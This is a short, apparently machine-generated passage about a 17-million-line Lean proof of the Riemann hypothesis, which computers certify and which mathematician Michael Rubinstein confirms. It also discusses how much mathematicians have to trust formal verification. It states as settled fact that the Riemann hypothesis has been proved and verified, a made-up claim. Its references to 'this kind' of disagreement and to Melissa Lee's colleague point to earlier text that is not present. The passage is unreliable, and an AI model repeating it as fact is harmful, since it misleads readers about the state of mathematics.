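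Physicists can settle a disagreement of this kind by redoing the calculation. Nobody could check the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis by reading it, but a computer could check every step. The proof therefore didn't need a patient reader, unlike the paper that Melissa Lee's colleague would have thrown away. After Lean's community certified the proof, the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed both it and a 76,000-line version with his own checks.

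Mathematicians who want to know why the Riemann hypothesis is true still need an argument they can follow, and a strange style of reasoning makes that harder. But their unease no longer affects whether they should accept the result. People must still read the Lean statement of the theorem carefully to check that it means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, because the computer confirms only that the proof establishes the statement as written.
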